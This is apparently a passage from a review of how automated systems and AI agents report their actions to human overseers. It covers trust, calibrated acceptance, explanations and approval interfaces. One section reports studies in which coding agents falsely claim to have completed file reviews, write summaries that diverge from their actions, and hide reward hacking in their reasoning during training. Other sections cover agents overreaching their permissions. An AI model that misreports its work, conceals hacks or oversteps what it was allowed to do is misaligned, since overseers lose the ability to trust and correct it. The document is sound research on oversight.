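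By the usual convention, any value above 0.14 is a large effect, so feedback's effect on satisfaction also counts as large, although it was only 4.3 points. Experiments in which everyone tries every version tend to produce high values, because the calculation also ignores stable differences between generous and harsh raters. Measured in points, which are easier to interpret, reliability affected satisfaction about eight times as much as feedback did.

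The comparison partly reflects what the researchers chose to test. They varied reliability widely but gave only a confidence score as feedback, and a fuller explanation might have had more effect. The ticks and crosses also made reliability unusually easy to judge. People who rarely find out whether a system was right may depend more on its feedback.

Showing the system's confidence significantly raised satisfaction only for the least reliable system, which made just as many mistakes with the display as without it. When participants were free to choose, the display noticeably improved their accuracy only with the most reliable system. Feedback can therefore make people more satisfied with a poor system without making it better, so satisfaction ratings can be a misleading measure of whether a display works.

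The increase in satisfaction may still have been reasonable. The confidence scores reflected how difficult the trial was and how reliable the system was, and a poor system that shows when it is uncertain is arguably better to work with than one that doesn't. Vantrepotte and colleagues report no such pattern for usefulness, which is a reason for caution because the two ratings usually rise and fall together.

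Reliability also affected how people responded to losing the choice. They were generally less confident that a decision was right when the computer had made it, but this difference was not significant with the most reliable system. The acceptability ratings can't show whether people also minded losing the choice less with that system, because each block mixed free and imposed choices.

The results fit poorly with Pagliari and colleagues' proposal that a stronger sense of agency makes a system more acceptable. Temporal binding, the disputed measure of agency that Vantrepotte and colleagues used, was strongest with the least reliable system, which participants liked less than the most reliable one. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that binding reflected effort, and that participants worked harder when they couldn't depend on the computer.

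### Calibrated acceptance

Researchers call trust *calibrated* when it matches what a system can do. Similarly, *calibrated acceptance* rises and falls with the system's quality. Participants in the dot experiment strongly preferred the better system, so their acceptance was fairly well calibrated. The confidence display made it slightly less calibrated because it raised satisfaction mainly with the worst system.

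Suppose pilots rate a good autopilot 70 out of 100 and a poor one 30, and engineers then add explanations to both. If the ratings become 80 and 40, the explanations have made both autopilots more popular, and pilots distinguish between them as clearly as before. If the ratings become 70 and 40, pilots distinguish between them less clearly. If they become 70 and 20, the explanations have lowered average acceptance, but probably by exposing the poor autopilot's faults. Researchers who measured only average acceptance would count this last result as a failure, although of the three it would best help an airline choose which autopilot to buy.

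People also need to adjust how much they rely on a single system from one case to the next. If an adviser is right three times out of four, people should reject some of its recommendations, and a good explanation should help them see which ones.

### Catching wrong advice

Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether explanations and stated confidence help people do this. In their study, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles in 200 missions, with an automated adviser that was right 75% of the time. Each student did half the missions with a basic display and half with a fuller one that showed how the adviser had calculated its scores. For 67 of the students, each recommendation also came with a label of "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the researchers had explained meant 90% and 60%.

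The fuller display raised trust and usability ratings and lowered workload. It also led students to decide faster and accept more of the correct recommendations, but they did not reject more of the wrong ones.

Signal detection theory separates two reasons for this kind of change. People may have become better at distinguishing right advice from wrong, or they may simply have become more willing to agree. If H is the proportion of correct advice that a person accepts and F is the proportion of wrong advice that they accept, then:

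sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a more negative c means a stronger tendency to agree.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a student gets 75 correct recommendations and 25 wrong ones. With the basic display, she accepts 60 of the correct ones (H = 0.80) and 10 of the wrong ones (F = 0.40). With the fuller display, she accepts 66 of the correct ones and still accepts 10 of the wrong ones. Her sensitivity rises from 1.09 to 1.43, and her bias goes from −0.29 to −0.46, which means a stronger tendency to agree. Tatasciore and colleagues also found both increases.

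This student makes 81 correct decisions instead of 75, so some extra trust in the adviser is justified. But she catches no more of its mistakes than before, and catching mistakes is a large part of why she has the authority to overrule it. The designers could not learn this from her higher trust rating.

Labels showing how confident the adviser was had no overall effect on students' accuracy, trust, workload or ratings of usability. But when the adviser was labelled only somewhat confident, students rejected more of its wrong recommendations and also more of its correct ones, took longer and found the work harder. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The labels also didn't make the fuller display more helpful, although the researchers had thought low confidence might prompt students to study it more closely.

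The labels may have made little difference because they did not separate good advice from bad clearly enough. A recommendation with a 60% chance of being right is still worth accepting if the person has no other information, so the label could help only by prompting a closer check. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Low-confidence advice from that aid was right only 25% of the time, so pilots did well to reject it. Information about confidence made them less likely to follow wrong advice.

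How reliable people expect automation to be can also determine whether they use its explanations. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff and colleagues told participants before each block of missions how reliable an automated adviser would be. When participants expected lower reliability, a fuller explanation made them less likely to reject correct advice and more likely to reject wrong advice. When they expected high reliability, they tended to accept wrong advice even with the fuller explanation. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that participants did not examine the explanation closely enough.

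This is almost the reverse of the dot experiment, where feedback improved accuracy only with the most reliable system, probably because the feedback served different purposes. A confidence score from a reliable system points to the right answer, and people need only follow it. An explanation of how the adviser reached its recommendation helps people find errors only if they look for them, and they have less reason to look when the adviser has a good reputation.

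### An agent that gave authority back

Feedback can also fail because people object to something the system has done. In *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kroon (2025) studied this with 30 people who each led two simulated robots on a search-and-rescue mission. One robot followed the leader's instructions. The other explored by itself but had to ask the leader before getting help from the first robot. About four minutes into the mission, it took the first robot without asking.

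The offending robot then promised to do better. For half the participants, it also gave back some of its authority. It began to recommend actions instead of announcing them, and participants got a button to stop it from requesting the other robot's help. Nine of these 15 participants used the button. The table shows average trust scores at three points in the mission.

| When participants rated their trust | Promise only | Promise and return of authority |
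|---|---|---|
| Before the robot overstepped | 66.3 | 63.8 |
| Just after | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| At the end | 58.8 | 55.1 |

After the promise, trust fell by another 1.4 points in the group that got only a promise and by another 5.9 or 6.6 points in the other group, depending on which of Kroon's figures is correct. The difference between the groups was not significant.

Returning authority to participants did not help, although drivers in the British speed-limiter trials apparently felt in control because they could override the limiter. Kroon suggests that the extra messages and the button may have reminded participants of what the robot had done. The button also gave them another decision to make during an already demanding task, and stopping the robots from working together left participants with more to do.

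But the experiment is weak evidence that returning authority doesn't help. With 15 people in each group, it could have missed a moderate benefit. The simulation also slowed down badly during the mission, which may have lowered trust in both groups. Some participants did not mind the robot's initiative, and one seemed not to have noticed it, so trust may have needed little repair. Both groups received a promise, so the experiment can't show whether the promise itself helped. Kroon also measured trust rather than acceptance, and a leader might trust a robot less but still prefer an arrangement that lets them restrain it.

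### Wrong explanations of good driving

Even a system that does its job well can lose acceptance if its explanations are wrong. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) examined this in automated cars, and *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) presents the same kind of comparison in more detail. The car drove equally well in every condition, but its explanations either were accurate or had a low or high level of error.

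As errors in the car's explanations increased, people felt less comfortable relying on the car, were less willing to do so and were less satisfied with the explanations. Their confidence in its driving ability fell from 5.16 with accurate explanations to 3.68 with a low level of error and 2.84 with a high level. Accurate explanations did not guarantee acceptance, since people's comfort and willingness to rely on the car were only middling to low even then.

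These people reacted sensibly given what they knew, although their acceptance was poorly calibrated if it should depend on the quality of the driving, which did not change. If a car brakes for a pedestrian but its message gives a traffic light as the reason, the car may have misread the scene and stopped safely by luck. The error is a warning about future driving if the software that controls the car also produces the explanation, but the car may be perfectly safe if a separate program writes the messages. A passenger usually cannot tell which is the case.

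The difficulty and potential harm of the driving situation affected people's comfort and willingness to rely on the car more when its explanations contained a few errors than when they were accurate. When explanations were very poor and the driving was difficult, people seemed to judge them more leniently, perhaps because they didn't expect the car to explain a complicated situation well.

### Reports that AI agents write about their own work

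People can check a car's explanation against the road in front of them, but users of AI agents often have much less to check an explanation against. For example, a coding agent is a program built on a language model that edits files and runs commands for a programmer. The programmer may do something else in the meantime and return to a summary the agent wrote.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, explain why an agent's summary of its own behaviour differs from the feedback in most research on trust in automation. In a cockpit or control room, engineers decide what a display shows and connect it to the equipment. An agent's summary is text generated by the same process whose behaviour it describes, and nothing guarantees that it matches what the agent did.

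They compared such summaries with the automatic records of 5,851 real coding sessions. A summary mentioned only about one action in 11, and someone who read it could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the record. These low figures are not in themselves a sign of dishonesty, because a summary should leave most things out and each claim could match only one action. For example, "I read all the test files" would count as covering a single file. Summaries were equally incomplete whether or not the session later needed human correction, which is more worrying because readers could not use a summary's coverage to decide when to check. The more an agent departed from its original plan, the more its summary also tended to resemble the plan instead of the work.

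In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested directly for false reports. They gave agents built on 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, sets of files to review and asked them to describe how much they had covered. The files were small enough for every model to process in full. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

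In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened or unread by this lenient standard. It disclosed the gap in only about a fifth of its reports on these incomplete reviews. In 52.8% of them it claimed that the review was complete, and in the rest it did not mention that anything was missing. The proportion of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for one version of GPT-5.6.

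The false claims also hid worse work. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. The researchers only compared each agent's report with the record of its actions, so they did not need to decide whether it meant to deceive anyone. The results come from file reviews, and the rates may differ in other kinds of work.

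Users encounter the same problem outside the laboratory. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified users' accounts of agents that had failed them, and 10.3% of the accounts involved an agent misstating what it had done. One user found that an agent had missed one of the 15 files it was supposed to update, although it had reported otherwise. The accounts cover only failures that people discovered and chose to write about, so the percentage doesn't show how often agents' reports are wrong.

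None of these studies measured acceptance, but they show how an agent could gain it without deserving it. Participants in the dot experiment could see from the ticks and crosses how often each system was wrong, and they rated the systems accordingly. A user who sees only an agent's own summary cannot check for errors this way, so if the summary is confident and complete, the user may be as satisfied with a careless review as with a thorough one.

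Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model on a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. During the run, the model's solutions showed more signs of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading to get a high score). Yet language about hacking became 61% less frequent, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Such language stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure. The affected run was small, was not part of any Google product, and concerned the model's reasoning rather than its reports to users. Rewarding agents for reports that users like could plausibly cause a similar problem, because a report of unfinished work is less pleasant to read than a claim of success.

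## How should a system report its actions to the people who share authority with it?

An accurate report is of little use if it arrives too late or if people cannot act on it. Designers have to decide what a system should report, when and through which sense, and what people can do in response. Experiments support some of the usual advice on these decisions, but much of it comes from expert judgement or from theory alone.

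Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, describe three requirements for people and robots that work together:

- **Observability:** each can see the relevant parts of the other's status, and what information the other has about the task and its surroundings.
- **Predictability:** each behaves regularly enough that the other can plan around it.
- **Directability:** each can influence what the other does, through commands, suggestions or warnings.

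With an autopilot that steers around storms, observability means the pilot can see the storm and the new heading. Predictability means the pilot can tell when the next turn will come, and directability means the pilot can refuse the turn or choose another route. These features are hard to add later. *How to make automated systems team players* argues that designers need to build in observability and directability from the beginning.

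Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, reviewed 12 articles and concluded that oversight requires more than transparency, because an overseer needs the power to intervene as well as an understanding of the system. A pilot who could see every planned turn but not refuse one, for example, would have no authority. People also need enough time to intervene. Saghafian and colleagues cite research which found that people in automated cars often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they take over. A driver who gets ten seconds' warning may therefore have the authority to take over but lack what Flemisch and colleagues call the ability.

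### What to report

Johnson and colleagues advise designers to aim for sufficient information, since too much can be as harmful as too little. In their method, designers list the parts of a task and record who could do each part, how reliably, and who could help. If a robot sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug and a person could help, that person needs to see which object the robot has picked out and have a way to correct it. Designers can leave out information that nobody would act on. This advice rests mainly on theory. They also used the method in a robotics contest with 26 teams, but a contest between whole systems can't show how much the choice of information contributed.

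NASA tested more specific advice with a planner that recommends alternative airports when a flight has to divert. The first version showed little about how it weighed distance, fuel, weather and other factors. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues compared a basic and an enhanced version at a simulated ground station. Four airline dispatchers, who follow flights from the ground, and two pilots monitored up to 30 aircraft. Each participant worked one 50-minute session with each version and handled about six diversions per session.

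The enhanced version showed the factors behind each recommendation in familiar units, such as nautical miles, instead of as a score. It also showed each factor's weight, and operators could change the weights and run the planner again. A checklist marked which tasks belonged to the operator and which to the automation. In one medical emergency, the planner recommended Cheyenne even though Denver was closer, because Cheyenne's trauma centre was only three nautical miles from the airport. An operator who thought landing quickly mattered more could raise the weight on arrival time.

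All six participants preferred the enhanced version. They were more confident that they had chosen suitable airports, averaging 7.83 out of 9 compared with 6.33 for the basic version. They rated the planner's recommendations as more acceptable (6.67 against 5.33), but this difference was not significant, and they were hardly more willing to rely on the planner without hesitation (5.67 against 5.17). With six people, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The enhanced version added both the explanations and the adjustable weights, so participants may have preferred it because they knew more, had more control, or both.

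Researchers later put the planner on a tablet in a Boeing 737 simulator, along with an automated checklist and voice commands. Twelve airline pilots each flew three scenarios with these tools and three without. They strongly preferred having the tools on four of five questions, all but the one about situation awareness. Their self-rated situation awareness (SART) and workload did not differ significantly with and without the tools. The pilots therefore wanted the tools without feeling better informed, which is more evidence that preference is a poor guide to awareness.

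Some of the pilots' comments were more useful to designers than their ratings. The tablet's map did not show storms, so pilots sometimes wondered why the planner had avoided airspace that looked clear. A display should at least show the information that explains a system's surprising choices.

People under time pressure need less information from a system. In *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, Midwood (2026) suggests giving fighter pilots a recommendation, the reason for it, the system's confidence and its next action. This proposal is theoretical, but it fits the finding that ship navigators took longer to understand a collision-avoidance system when the display included its reasoning.

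### When to report it

A system can announce an action beforehand, explain it while it happens or summarise it afterwards.

| Time of the report | What people can do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Prepare, and stop the action if they have the power and the time | Frequent announcements interrupt people, who may stop reading them |
| During the action | Follow progress and correct mistakes before they build up | It competes with other tasks for attention |
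| After the action | Catch up, check the result and undo what they can | It comes too late if the action is irreversible |

Announcing actions in advance has the best experimental support as a way to gain acceptance, from Le Goff and colleagues' aircraft experiments. Explanations during an action helped nuclear operators when the explanations included the cause of a failure. But these experiments used different systems and measures, so they can't establish the best time to report. The case for announcing irreversible actions in advance is mostly logical, since a later report can't give people a choice.

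People can also miss reports made during an action. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written by a committee, points out that transparency helps only once people are paying attention to the system, and that people who supervise automation will usually be attending to something else. The committee therefore wants better ways to alert people to unusual events and to rebuild their awareness quickly. This is expert judgement, and it agrees with Norman's complaint that the 747's crew could have seen the autopilot's corrections but had no reason to look.

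An announcement also has to give people enough time to respond. In *Principles for ‘intelligent assistant’ systems in future flight deck design*, Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026) tested short warnings with four professional pilots in a simulator. Each pilot flew alone, as if the other crew member were incapacitated. When an engine's oil became too hot, an automated assistant worked through the shutdown checklist, counting down five to ten seconds before each action so that the pilot could step in.

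The pilots had helped set these intervals, but in the simulator they found them too short to check what the assistant was about to do. They also wanted to start descending and speak to air traffic control before dealing with the checklist. One pilot warned that a longer countdown would draw attention away from almost everything else. Participants suggested a button to start the assistant when they were ready.

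### Which sense to use

Saunders and colleagues tried three kinds of feedback: a colour-coded display, a voice that narrated the checklist, and throttle levers that moved when the assistant changed the thrust. All four pilots tried each kind separately, and two also tried them together. The researchers interviewed the pilots after each scenario.

The pilots disliked constant narration, mainly because it could drown out air traffic control. They preferred chimes, or a voice they could switch on and off. Saunders and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the interviews that speech helped the pilots follow the assistant. They suggest relying on visual and physical feedback where possible, but say their study did not establish the best combination.

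Four pilots can reveal a problem the designers have missed, such as a voice that talks over the radio, but they can't show how common it is. Even if the four were a random sample of pilots and all agreed on something, as few as 40% of all pilots could plausibly agree. The study also used interviews instead of testing awareness, so it can't show which kind of feedback kept pilots best informed.

Signals delivered by touch don't compete with speech. Saghafian and colleagues cite research suggesting that, in partly automated vehicles, vibrating displays worn on the body direct people's attention more effectively than visual or audible signals. But a vibration can convey little about why something is happening, so it is better suited to getting attention than to explaining an action.

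### Steering that drivers can feel

The moving throttle levers informed pilots about something the assistant was doing anyway. In *haptic shared control*, by contrast, a car's automation steers by applying a force to the steering wheel, and that same force lets the driver feel which way the automation is steering. The driver can follow or resist it, so no separate override is needed.

*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents a debate about how to automate driving that researchers at Delft University of Technology have held in their lectures over ten years. Abbink argues for haptic shared control, and de Winter argues for traded control, in which either the driver or the automation steers.

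Abbink mainly argues that drivers who feel the automation working are ready when it reaches its limits. They can also correct it without switching it off. In one simulator study, the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers using haptic shared control stayed in their lane, while those who had handed over the steering left the road. Abbink would use traded control only once automation is reliable enough for manufacturers to accept responsibility while it is on.

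De Winter replies that such failures are rare and that the everyday benefits are small. On a narrow road, haptic shared control reduced drivers' average distance from the centre of the lane only from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres, and they drove faster with it (113 km/h instead of 106). The system's force may also be too weak to feel when the driver and automation agree, so the driver can't tell by touch whether the system is on. If they disagree about a lane change, they push against each other. Drivers of commercially available cars reported relatively low trust in lane-keeping assistance, partly because of discomfort.

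De Winter also objects that keeping drivers involved preserves their mistakes. De Winter used simulator results to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies, assuming the automation steered correctly in 99% of them. There would be 10 collisions if the automation took over, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance. De Winter argues that taking over would still result in fewer crashes if the automation were right only 75% of the time.

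Petermeijer thinks both sides of the debate have chosen convenient evidence. In a test-track experiment by Petermeijer and colleagues, the automation steered a car uncomfortably close to a parked one. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Drivers with haptic shared control could steer further away and keep the automation on, but they felt the wheel push back. Drivers preferred haptic shared control to traded control. This is the most direct evidence on acceptance in the debate, although it covers only one manoeuvre. Petermeijer also warns that a driver with both hands on the wheel may still be thinking about something else.

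Petermeijer's compromise is to trade control where the surroundings are simple and drivers have plenty of time to take over, and to share it where the automation's limits are hard to predict. This hypothesis is based on expert judgement and would apply only to tasks like steering, because a system can use force to convey direction and urgency, but not to explain why one airport is better than another.

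### What people can do in response

Pilots in Saunders and colleagues' study could stop the assistant at any time, but any intervention switched it off completely, so a pilot who objected to one step lost help with all the others. One pilot complained that "if I disagreed, I got no control". By contrast, NASA's planner let people change one priority and keep using the system, and haptic shared control lets drivers correct a single movement.

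Midwood predicts that people will cope better with automation whose help increases in reversible steps than with automation that takes over all at once, except when immediate action is needed. Midwood also recommends that the modes for giving advice, asking for consent and acting in an emergency look clearly different, so that pilots know what power they have at each moment. Both proposals are theoretical.

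Some experiments support letting people decide how much the automation does. The National Academies committee cites a 2021 review by Calhoun, which found that this arrangement generally produced better performance and workload than letting the automation decide, and that people preferred it. Calhoun noted that there were few studies, and the committee adds that people are sometimes too busy to change the level of automation. One remedy is a "playbook" of preset behaviours. With NASA's planner, for example, operators could select a medical emergency and get suitable weights and a checklist without setting everything up themselves.

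### Plans and approval requests from AI agents

It is harder to decide how AI agents should report their actions because they can do many different things, often while the user is doing something else. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, including finding a payment deadline, planning a schedule and emailing a professor. The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first.

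Students wanted the agent to ask before acting more strongly after the email task (an average of 4.65 out of 5) than after the other tasks (2.40 to 2.85). They also trusted the agent least on the email task, at 3.10. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", which is unhappiness that an agent acted without authorisation, even if it did the job well. One student who had told the agent to send the email still thought it should have waited for a review.

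The students also rated the email task as the least successful, so the quality of the work may partly explain their lower trust. Fifteen of the 20 students asked for better previews, but the researchers did not test an agent that showed a preview, so the results are evidence only that people want them.

Showing users the whole plan in advance may not be enough for them to catch its errors. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested agents on everyday jobs, varying how much users took part in planning and in carrying out the plan. It warns that agents can produce plausible plans that mislead users into trusting them, and that participants may have missed convincing errors. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) summarises the results as showing that agents are useful when the plan is good and the user stays involved. Full user control is unattractive for a simple job like setting an alarm, because supervising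 the agent can take longer than doing the job.

Asking for approval of each action also has problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in users' review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave too little information for users to make a sensible decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain any code.

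Users could instead write rules in advance about what an agent may do, as Pochampally and colleagues recommend. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approval requests. Among the first 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach, meaning actions beyond what the task required or allowed, than approval requests did. Only 16 of these people had written rules, but the result was similar in the full sample, so people may not be good at setting an agent's limits even if they want to. Approval requests were also far from reliable, since people approved 40% of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

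Clearer requests for approval may help people understand what they are approving. Suppose a user lets an agent read customer records and send emails, but forbids it to send the records outside the company. A request to send one email looks harmless unless the user remembers that the agent has just copied the records into it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared a log with requests that stated the consequence of the next action, taking earlier ones into account. People given these requests understood the situation better and decided faster. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, but the sample was too small to be sure of this difference. The requests and the log contained the same evidence, so the improvement in understanding probably came from how the requests presented it.

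### Progress displays and activity logs

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites data from the AI company Anthropic suggesting that as users gain experience, they let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. To supervise agents this way, users need to see when something is going wrong.

In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how to show an agent's actions to people who are busy with something else. Thirty participants did arithmetic while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had the agent make two errors in each column, and participants lost points for any they left uncorrected. Participants used three interfaces: an ordinary chat, a chat with a small window of text updates, and a system called Sidekick.

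Sidekick's small window changed from green to yellow, then orange, then red as the agent's failed actions accumulated, and the agent paused at red. When participants returned to the agent, Sidekick replayed and summarised what the agent had done. While they watched, Sidekick narrated the agent's actions and highlighted them on the screen.

| Interface | Spreadsheet errors | Spreadsheet score | Time per check on the agent |
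|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.51 | 78.9 | 12.8 seconds |
| Chat and text updates | 2.32 | 68.9 | 10.5 seconds |
| Sidekick | 1.31 | 98.4 | 8.6 seconds |

Participants made significantly better use of the agent with Sidekick, and their arithmetic did not get worse. The time they spent checking on the agent did not change significantly. The text updates were no better than the chat, perhaps because the window's colour never changed. One participant said that this "made it seem everything was fine". Sidekick's colours, summaries and narration were tested together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

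Sidekick made participants better at supervising the agent. They found it more helpful than the other interfaces and felt better able to intervene in time, but they did not trust the agent more. This is a good result, because the agent was equally prone to errors in all three conditions.

A separate AI model compared screenshots from before and after each action to judge whether it had worked, so the colours also did not depend on the agent's own account. This model can make mistakes too, but the check offers some protection against the false reports that Smyth and colleagues found.

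Feedback at each step can also help people who cannot easily check the screen. *Morae* (2025) describes an agent for screen-reader users that pauses when the user has a choice to make and gives audio feedback on each action. Participants rated their awareness of the agent's actions and results significantly higher than they did with two other agents. These self-ratings are weaker evidence than Sidekick's lower error count.

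Users may also want to check on a long task when nothing has gone wrong. *Calm Agent* (2026), a design framework, proposes a single view where they can see the task's state, change the goal or take direct control at any time, and where the agent's requests for attention also appear. This combines observability with directability, since users can intervene in the same place they monitor the task.

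Logs are also popular. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 57.9% of survey respondents wanted lasting information or a log of what their agents had done, and 47.7% wanted greater transparency about the agents' activity. But one respondent wanted to restrict agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to watch them all the time. Giving the agent less authority would reduce that user's need for feedback.
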